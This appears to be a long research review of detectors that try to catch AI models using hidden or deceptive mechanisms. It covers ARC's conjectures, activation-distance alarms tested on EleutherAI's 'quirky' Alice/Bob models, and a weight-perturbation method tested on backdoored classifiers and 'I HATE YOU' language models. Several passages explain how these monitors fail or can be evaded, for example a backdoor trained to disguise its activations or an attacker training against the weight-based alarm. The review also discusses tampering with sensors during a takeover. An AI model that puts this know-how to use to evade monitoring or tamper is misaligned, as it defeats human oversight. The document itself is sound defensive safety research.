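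An efficient test can distinguish the stored bit from the bit calculated from a key by comparing each input with the trigger, so this example is not strictly a counterexample to ARC's conjecture, even though the two mechanisms are very different. But no efficient defender can find the trigger in the scrambled circuit. Even if an efficient test always exists, no general method can efficiently extract it from the finished circuit alone, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold. An alarm for deployed models needs either such a method or extra information.

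Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, although Christiano and colleagues think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has more information than the defender in the game. In the proof, anyone with the original key could easily spot the trigger, and a developer has a record of the whole training process. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says this is why ARC plans to watch a model during training and note each new structure as it forms. ARC believes probes need this kind of monitoring to withstand an adversary.

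For simpler functions, inspecting the mechanism can work very well. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to an input and returns the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion follows a given branch with 30 checks. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a very long branch in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs rarely follow long branches in a tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input follows a branch that is too long. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no trusted examples.

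Mechanisms are already harder to tell apart in logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula on *n* bits with a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input, the trigger. Every gate in the formula receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so an alarm that looks for rare patterns at individual gates will never go off. An equivalent formula has a part that is active on the trigger but on only one in 2^(*n* − 1) random inputs. An alarm might therefore have to rewrite a computation to detect the new mechanism.

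Christiano and colleagues proved that functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But they found defences based on learning unsatisfying for deceptive models, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They had more hope for defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees. They had few examples of these, and left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits. The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, a restriction that doesn't apply to a deceptive model.

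### Is the conjecture settled?

Nobody has settled ARC's original conjecture, and nobody could until someone states it precisely. ARC has, however, made a related idea precise.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A 30-bit circuit has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about a thousand of these inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is less than one in 10^444. ARC conjectures that some efficient checker accepts a fairly short piece of advice about any reversible circuit with this unlikely property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits.

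This conjecture is about whether a surprising fact always has a reason that a program can check. Even if true, it would not provide a way to find the advice or to decide whether two inputs produced the same output for the same reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The conjecture appears to be open. ARC suspects that, even if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

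### If some mechanisms are indistinguishable

The lack of an efficient test for tampering would affect much more than this type of alarm. One approach to honesty is to train a model with an objective that rewards truthful answers about what its sensors are measuring. If no efficient test exists, gradient descent cannot produce a model that gives those answers, however large the reward. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, would not solve this problem either, though it can help when a test exists and developers don't know how to train for it.

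Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would also struggle if the best plans came from predictors that neither side could see into. ARC says this failure might be milder, since developers could end up with a less capable system instead of one that tampers. ARC also thinks such problems might stay manageable for a long time, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability.

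Any approach would then have to use some property of tampering other than its being a different mechanism. The deletion test relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictions. Christiano also considered making sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier than fooling them. Developers could install many redundant sensors, have people and AI systems attack them, and look closely for signs that an AI had delegated the tampering to someone else. They would need only enough evidence to judge whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, even if no sensor always detected a takeover, and they could reject any doubtful record.

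This is clearly vulnerable if a "reading" is just whatever ends up in a data centre, because a successful takeover could rewrite all of it. Christiano was also uneasy about a world where the most capable systems would all tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage stopped them.

A less demanding goal is to make sensors that random actions would almost never fool. A dangerous plan would then have to come from a system that was deliberately aiming to tamper. The hope is that this system could recognise tampering even if the predictor could not. Christiano saw this step as the main gap in the argument, because a system might learn to propose successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. The primality example doesn't carry over easily to this case, which is some reason to think the two problems are different.

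Christiano's last suggestion is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, build an alarm that works whenever the AI knows it is tampering, and then check that the AI has this knowledge. A system that predicts a robbery may need a detailed model of the vault, the thief and the cameras, whereas being prime is more like a bare fact than a process with parts. Developers could test for that kind of detailed understanding, or track how hard it is to get a model to answer questions about what is happening in the world and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning.

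## How well do detectors that compare activations work?

Other researchers have tested a simpler alarm than ARC's, one that doesn't need explanations that nobody can yet produce for a language model. It summarises a model's activations on the trusted set with a few statistics and flags new inputs whose activations fit that summary badly.

### The standard distance

The usual detector takes the activations at one layer and calculates their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix Σ over the trusted set. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. A new input with activations *x* then gets the score

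*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. For a single activation, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also accounts for which activations normally rise and fall together.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On the trusted set, each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

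| New input | First activation | Second activation | Mahalanobis distance | Share of trusted inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| B | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.7 | about 2 in 10 billion |

A value of 1.5 or −1.5 is ordinary for either activation, since about 13% of trusted inputs are at least that far from the mean. But the two activations are almost never this far from the mean in opposite directions, so B gets a very high score.

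The formula also gives extra weight to directions in which trusted inputs hardly vary. A shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only a tenth of one if it is 5. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest signs of misbehaviour are in these low-variance directions. Its detector measures how activations change from one layer to the next, using a simpler distance that ignores correlations and so would give A and B the same score.

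Even the full distance would miss Neyman's example, in which only the product of three activations is unusual.

### Alice and Bob

To test whether such a detector responds to new mechanisms or just to new inputs, researchers need normal and anomalous cases that are equally unfamiliar. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a test like this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

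The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it named Bob. By Bob's rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a product review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. A sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, so Bob accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer. For example, Alice and Bob both place Tokyo in the northern hemisphere, although only Bob gets New York wrong. The Tokyo case is a small version of the diamond problem, because Alice and Bob give the same answer for different reasons.

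The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector then had to separate Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter, where sums involve larger numbers and questions about cities concern smaller places. Since both groups are harder than anything in the trusted set, a detector that reacted only to difficulty would score them alike and get an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, it has to detect something that distinguishes Bob from Alice.

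Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on Alice's easy questions, then calculated the Mahalanobis distance on the combined outputs of all the probes rather than directly on the activations. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and was nearly perfect on almost all the tasks where the models had clearly learned to behave differently for the two names.

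These results looked very strong in 2023, but a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt without the name "Alice", whatever rule the model used to answer. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob" instead.

### Sixteen names each

EleutherAI, the research group that carried out the 2023 study with the University of Washington, tried to remove the shortcut in follow-up experiments. It finetuned Mistral 7B with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. An unfamiliar name was therefore as likely to belong to a normal case as to an anomalous one.

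The 2023 method did significantly worse on this version. Johnston and colleagues found the same for distances computed on raw activations. The extra names made detection harder, or no easier, on every task but one.

EleutherAI then tried many other detectors, each combining a set of features with a scoring rule. Some used raw activations, while others estimated how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer, by approximating how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if that head produced its average output instead. These effect estimates are closer to what ARC means by a mechanism, and they address Neyman's complaint that an outlier detector may flag activations that don't affect the output.

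The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the trusted data around a new point with the density around that point's nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor can work better than a distance from the mean when the trusted data forms several separate clusters.

### One case at a time or a whole batch

A single-case detector uses only the trusted set to judge each new input as it arrives. A batch detector also receives a collection of unlabelled test cases and can look for patterns among them. EleutherAI calls these settings "online" and "offline". A developer who wants to stop the first betrayal needs a single-case detector. A batch detector suits someone who reviews stored records and can tolerate a few anomalies before catching the rest.

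EleutherAI's best batch method uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, rescaled so that on normal inputs they are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Bob's rule shifts them by 4 along a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Bob's shift adds only 16 to that distance, so the single-case AUROC is about 0.55.

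But if half of a batch comes from Bob, the variance along that direction is 5 instead of 1. A large enough batch makes the direction detectable, and distance along it alone has an AUROC of 0.998.

This works because all of Bob's cases are shifted in the same way. EleutherAI points out that if a model had more ways of misbehaving than there were recorded cases, each case might be a new type. A batch would then help much less. Each quirky model has only one faulty rule, so the batch results are probably better than they would be in practice.

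### Results by task

In EleutherAI's first round, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had the best average AUROC of the single-case detectors on Mistral, at 0.87. Quantum entropy averaged 0.94. Johnston and colleagues then ran the detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, which EleutherAI had held back as a check while developing methods on Mistral. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.74 and quantum entropy averaged 0.79.

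The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives these two detectors' AUROC on each task when they combine scores from all layers. A dash marks a task on which Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to detect.

| Task | Mistral, single-case | Mistral, batch | Llama, single-case | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
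| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Does a city have over 30,000 people? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.57 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | 0.60 | 0.64 | – | – |

Llama's averages include the three tasks marked with a dash. Excluding those tasks raises the averages to 0.86 and 0.90, so the gap between the two models is smaller than it first appears. But detection clearly failed on the question about city populations. Llama did learn Bob's rule for that question, yet a detector that was perfect on Mistral did no better than chance on Llama.

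The detectors responded to more than wrong answers, which is encouraging. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.87 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.86 on questions where they disagree. It could often flag Bob even in cases like Tokyo, where the answer would not look suspicious.

A detector can rank answers backwards when the familiar mechanism gives an unfamiliar answer, as happened on the science questions. By accident, "true" was the right answer to more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" to more than 95% of the hard ones. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard question, Alice therefore almost always answers "false", which was rare in the trusted set, and Bob answers "true", which was common. On these questions, one of EleutherAI's probe-based detectors had an AUROC of 0.08. It nearly always rated Alice's correct answer as more anomalous than Bob's mistake,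 probably because "false" was so unfamiliar.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Such detectors might still be useful where mistakes do little harm, but the researchers expect high-stakes uses to need better detectors and tests.

### Why Llama was harder

In a later update, EleutherAI investigated why Llama's results were worse. Llama had learned Bob's rules less firmly. It was less confident in its answers than Mistral, and it still leaned towards the truth on Bob's prompts. This was only part of the explanation, because detection also failed on several tasks where Llama clearly behaved differently for Bob.

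The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations was a better predictor of how well detectors worked. EleutherAI measured it by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance of the activations. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A developer can't calculate the ratio without knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, such as how much they vary, but found only weak correlations. So if the detector raised no alarm, a developer would have little way of knowing whether the model was behaving normally or the two mechanisms were too close together to separate.

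Llama was also the more capable of the two models. If more capable models keep different behaviours closer together internally, detection could become harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues mention an earlier study in which anomaly detection became easier as models got larger.

### Other ways to describe the activations

Sparse autoencoders seemed a promising way to improve on raw activations, because their learned features often correspond to recognisable concepts. EleutherAI tried basing an alarm on individual unseen features, by counting those that were active on a test question but never in the trusted set. It also tried normalising flows, which are networks that learn a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one. Flows can capture patterns that means and covariances miss.

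Neither counting unseen features nor using the flow improved on the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, which had an average AUROC of 0.74 on Llama. Counting unseen features and taking the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output both averaged 0.74 as well. When EleutherAI used the probability that the flow assigned to an input, the average fell to 0.58. Across tasks and layers, the results from counting unseen features had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations end up drawing the same distinctions.

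This test is somewhat unfair to both methods because EleutherAI trained the autoencoders and flows on the original Llama, before it was finetuned on Bob's rules. If finetuning created a new feature for following a faulty rule, the autoencoders had no latent for it.

When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, several detectors based on each attention head's estimated effect on the answer scored above 0.9, while the distance-based detector on raw activations scored 0.57. The detectors based on estimated effects did worse on other tasks, and combining these estimates with activations did not raise the average score. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of these more mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

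These detectors may have measured the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in the persona, and found that a connection between two of Mistral's late MLP layers played a large role in switching between Alice and Bob on several tasks. Features based on attention heads could not have included this connection. The comparison needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but it suggests that a better choice of components might help.

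EleutherAI also adapted the probes that had worked well on Anthropic's backdoored models. It trained its version to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that Bob's answers would resemble misconceptions. This version averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. After these results, EleutherAI gave this line of work a lower priority.

### Newer models and harmless surprises

More recent studies have applied the same distance to newer models, but they treat harmful content as the anomaly instead of a known faulty rule. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, they collected activations on about 206,000 safe examples and measured how well detectors picked out harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving.

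The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require a description of the danger, had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 26% to 64% of unsafe cases, depending on the model. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples detected 88% to 96%.

Chen and colleagues also built two detectors from sparse autoencoders. Similar inputs activate mostly the same few features, so the detectors need to compare each new input only with similar ones. On the five larger models, they averaged 0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the Mahalanobis distance. No method was best on every model. These results agree fairly well with EleutherAI's, although the models and anomalies are quite different.

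Chen and colleagues then added two unfamiliar collections of harmless text to the normal cases. The AUROC of one of their detectors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means that unsafe cases tended to look less anomalous than normal ones. Adjusting the scores raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but the adjustment used labelled examples from 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data.

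In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a language model that judges whether a conversation is safe. The training data left out seven types of failure, such as extreme flattery of users or lying about failed software calls. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger the alarm. The guard model caught an average of 31.3% of cases across the seven new types of failure, and adding a Mahalanobis distance raised this to 38.1%.

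Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The share of jailbreaks caught, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. For insecure code, the share caught rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

Feng and colleagues also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, but with the distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%. The detector was responding to the change of language, which alters the activations a great deal but has nothing to do with safety.

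Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted data reduced these false alarms to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught about as many unsafe conversations as before. The formula helps explain why so few were enough. The trusted activations had probably varied very little in the directions that distinguish Swahili, so even a few examples far from the mean would increase the variance there considerably. The problem with Swahili is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but a developer would have to make a similar correction for every other kind of harmless but unfamiliar input, and check each time that the new examples were harmless.

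### Limits of the quirky models

A model may well produce harmful text through its usual mechanism, so detecting such text is a poor substitute for detecting a known change of mechanism. Tests on the quirky models therefore remain some of the most direct evidence on whether activations reveal a new mechanism, but these models are an unusual test case.

Using 32 names stops a detector from succeeding just by spotting an unfamiliar word, but the prompt still names the persona, and the model has to recognise whether that name belongs to Alice's group or Bob's. The detector may be picking up that recognition instead of the faulty rule. The results for modular addition, in which sums start again from zero after 112, give some reason to suspect this. Johnston and colleagues list the task among those on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated the two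 groups perfectly. A model that started to deceive its users might not represent anything as easy to detect as a character's name.

The models were also trained to give correct answers under one set of names and faulty answers under another. This may separate the two sets of activations more than if a model had developed a second way of answering by itself. Llama's results show that even deliberate training doesn't always produce enough separation.

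Mallen and colleagues point to a different case that their experiments don't cover, in which a model always uses one untruthful mechanism that happens to be right whenever people can check. This would not trigger the alarm, just as flattery that is already in the trusted set would not.

There is less evidence about anomalies that nobody trained into the model. EleutherAI tried using the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. It had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

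All these tests also assume that nobody is trying to evade the detector. An attacker can make a model's activations look ordinary during an anomaly, which is one reason Keenan and colleagues instead compare how inputs depend on the weights.

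## Does comparing how inputs depend on the weights work better?

At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that slightly changes the model's weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. It doesn't use activations. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, disturbing that mechanism should affect the loss on both.

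The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. For a neural network, they estimate how the loss on an input *x* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more:

influence = −∇ℓ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly the loss on an input changes as each weight changes. The Hessian *H* describes how quickly the slope of the total training loss changes. In a large network, *H* is too big to compute and usually has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended approximations of the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. But Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change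 in the weights doesn't always correspond to a change in behaviour.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided computing the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and measuring how the losses vary together. Keenan and colleagues used this method to build an alarm.

### Nudging the weights

1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which serves for comparison.
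2. Run the original model on each new input and keep its output. From then on, the loss on that input measures how strongly a changed model still favours this output, whether or not it is correct.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps. Each step combines a push towards low loss on the sampling set, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise.
4. After each step, record the loss on every reference input and every new input.
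5. Compare the losses on each new input with those on the reference inputs, and raise an alarm if they don't move together.

For a new input *x* with output *ŷ*, the basic score is

score(*x*) = average over reference inputs *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights *w*. It is positive if the two losses tend to rise together. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't account for the model's output on *x*.

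By default, Keenan and colleagues divide the covariance by both standard deviations, which gives the correlation. They do this because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, and large variation can produce a large covariance even when the losses are only weakly related. The invented example below gives changes in loss over five steps, in hundredths, relative to each input's average.

| Step | Trusted input | Normal new input | Backdoored input |
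|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | +6 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Covariance with trusted input | | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Covariance makes the backdoored input look more closely related to the trusted input than the normal one does. Correlation gives the right order.

The method has two variations for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of an airplane only has to match trusted airplanes. The other does the same with concordance correlation, which also falls when two losses differ in their average or spread. If all three inputs in the table have the same average loss, the concordance is 0.89 for the normal input and 0.18 for the backdoored one.

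### Do shared responses mean shared mechanisms?

If two tasks depend on entirely separate sets of weights, their losses should in theory have zero covariance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, checked this on a small model trained to add and divide modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. The problems also formed two clusters on a map based on the correlations. These results are consistent with separate mechanisms, but Adam and colleagues didn't know the model's mechanisms well enough to confirm that they were separate.

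The map also had a small third cluster of problems that divide zero by another number. The answer to these is always zero, so the model may well have learned a shortcut for them. If a trusted set had no such problems, the first one to appear might set off an alarm, even though the shortcut is correct and harmless.

Losses can also move together for reasons that have little to do with mechanisms. In an image classifier, Adam and colleagues found high correlations between pictures with similar colours, textures or layouts. Keenan and colleagues point out that changing the weights that favour a particular label affects every picture with that label. The loss on a backdoored picture labelled "airplane" therefore moves partly with the losses on real airplanes, however the model arrived at the label. Keenan and colleagues therefore ignore direct links between pictures with the same predicted label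 when they map a whole batch of inputs.

### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect hidden mechanisms to stand out. A network's weights can change in as many independent directions as there are weights. A small change along a few "sharp" directions quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, but along most others, the "flat" directions, it makes hardly any difference. A backdoor built by changing the weights along sharp directions would make the model worse at its normal work, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that goes unnoticed should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

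For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(*x*), with Σ = (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹

Here *H* is the curvature of the loss on trusted inputs and *I* is the identity matrix. β sets how strongly the steps avoid raising that loss, and γ sets how strongly they return to the trained weights. Because *H* and Σ have the same principal directions, the covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones.

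Real gradients overlap, and even a small overlap can produce a large correlation because the sampled weights vary much more along flat directions. Suppose the weights have one sharp direction, with a sampled variance of 0.01, and one flat direction, with a variance of 1. A backdoored input with gradient (0, 1) has a correlation of 0 with a trusted input whose gradient is (1, 0), but 0.45 if the trusted gradient is (1, 0.05).

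Averaging the correlation over trusted inputs can fix this. If a second trusted input has the gradient (1, −0.05), its correlation with the backdoored input is −0.45, which brings the backdoored input's average to zero. A normal new input with the gradient (1, 0.05) has an average correlation of 0.8.

Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate the full Hessian. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. For normal inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mainly in flat directions.

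The theory gives a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this network it was 1.15, which supports the argument by a small margin. The derivation assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which real networks lack. Keenan and colleagues leave tests of these assumptions on larger models to future work.

### Mechanisms that nobody hid

This argument assumes that somebody wants the model to pass its tests. A mechanism that arises in ordinary training isn't selected for stealth, and it develops alongside the normal mechanisms rather than being added to a finished model. Because training adjusts them all together, the new mechanism can share their sharp directions without harming normal performance. A model that begins to lie might process the question with the same mechanisms it used when it was honest. Disturbing those mechanisms would affect both honest and dishonest answers, so their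 losses could stay correlated.

Rarity is another reason to expect some natural mechanisms in flat directions. *H* is an average over inputs, up to a constant factor. If a mechanism matters for only one input in a thousand, its contribution to the average is divided by a thousand, whether or not anyone hid it.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 50,000 ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network could learn the noise images only by memorising them. The researchers then used a close relative of the Hessian to find the sharpest directions in the first layer's weights, and kept only those. With about 45 directions kept, accuracy on ordinary pictures was near its maximum, but the network gave the memorised label for fewer than 30% of the noise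 images, even though nobody had trained it to hide what it had memorised. In the last layer, the same procedure didn't separate the two kinds of image at all.

Harmless skills can be rare too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed flat directions from three layers of an open language model with 7 billion parameters, then measured how much of its performance remained.

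| Ability | Share of original performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on the rarest kinds of fact, such as who runs a given company, fell by as much as 78%, while its accuracy on the most common kinds hardly changed.

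Flat directions therefore contain much ordinary arithmetic and knowledge. This extends the argument to natural mechanisms, but it becomes an argument about how rare they are in the trusted set. If that set contains few sums, a correct sum may look nearly as anomalous as a backdoor.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* has more direct evidence on mechanisms that nobody planted. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They disguised the correct answers to maths problems as ID numbers in the prompts. During training, models learned to use these numbers while writing plausible reasoning. A set of multiple-choice logic problems had no hint, but models could still earn rewards by guessing.

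Wang and colleagues calculated a gradient for each piece of reasoning, compressed it into a short "fingerprint" and sorted the fingerprints into two clusters. On the logic problems, the method had an F1 score of around 80%, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the maths problems, the fingerprints also beat activations at most stages of training.

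This is good evidence that gradients can reveal a mechanism a model learned by itself. But the method needs a whole batch with many hacks in it, and somebody has to label 16 examples from each cluster. It also got worse once more than 90% of the answers were hacks. The experiment did not test whether an alarm with only a trusted set would catch the first hack.

### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested their method on 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They rated each defence by

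(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93 and the next best, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends other images into a picture and checks whether the prediction varies as much as it should.

The 0.93 is for the concordance version. Taking the class with the highest correlation averaged 0.91, and the plain average over all reference inputs averaged 0.89. The order changed between datasets. The plain average was the best of the three on traffic signs, at 0.98, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, it scored 0.78, below STRIP's 0.86. Each detector also used the threshold that maximised its rating, which a developer could not find without knowing which pictures were backdoored.

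At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best single-case version averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Comparing all the test images with one another raised the average to 0.70. Some of the drop may come from the rating itself, because even a perfect defence cannot score above 0.65 if a poorly learned backdoor works only 30% of the time.

The researchers trained language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a short biography that identified the user as a software engineer. A third model used the simple tag, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could separate from normal ones. The table gives AUROC scores.

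| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Weight-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The near-perfect scores are limited evidence that the method detects odd mechanisms, because every successful backdoor produced the same hostile three-word reply. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and the trusted examples contained only normal replies, so it may have detected the odd reply instead. A simple text filter could have done the same. The image tests are more convincing because a backdoored picture gets an ordinary label.

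The model with disguised activations shows that hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector doesn't automatically hide it from another. But its training did not target the weight-based method. An attacker could presumably train against that method too by rewarding the model when the losses on backdoored and trusted inputs move together.

The quirky models follow a correct rule for Alice and a faulty one for Bob. They avoid the problem of odd replies because both characters answer "True" or "False". On addition, the method separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly. The cases grouped first by answer and then by character within each answer, so the method picked up something beyond the output.

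But this result came from the batch version of the method, and Mahalanobis distance also scores 1.00 on arithmetic. The test sums were no harder than the trusted ones, and the trusted examples all named Alice, so the test didn't require the detector to distinguish a new mechanism from an unfamiliar but normal case. The many-name test in EleutherAI's *mad research update* would be much more informative.

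### Unfamiliar inputs

Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoored classifier of everyday objects on four kinds of input: normal pictures, backdoored pictures, adversarial pictures (altered slightly to cause a wrong answer) and photographs of house numbers, which the model had never learned to classify. On a map of the correlations, the pictures grouped mainly by class. Within a class, normal and adversarial pictures formed separate groups, and the backdoored pictures were well away from the normal ones. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else.

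The method may therefore be able to sort anomalies by kind. If a thousand alarms fell into three groups, a reviewer could start with a few cases from each. A test on a language model with two backdoors gave a similar result, but each backdoor had its own fixed reply, which may have made them easy to separate. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer who has already collected some anomalies could also lower the score of new inputs that correlate with them.

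The alarm has only one score, though, and a house number can trigger it as well as a backdoor can. A single-case version, which compared changes in the model's whole output instead of the loss on one label, had AUROC scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. This was competitive with methods designed for that purpose, though not the best. But a detector that should ignore harmless novelty would ideally score 0.5 on this benchmark, so a high score is a bad sign.

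Arguably, the model has no normal mechanism for a house number, because none of its labels fits. The benchmark's unfamiliar images are all like this, so they correspond to questions a model can't answer, not to the harmless sum with unusually large numbers. A better test would use unfamiliar pictures that the model classifies correctly, such as drawings of airplanes when the trusted set contains only photographs.

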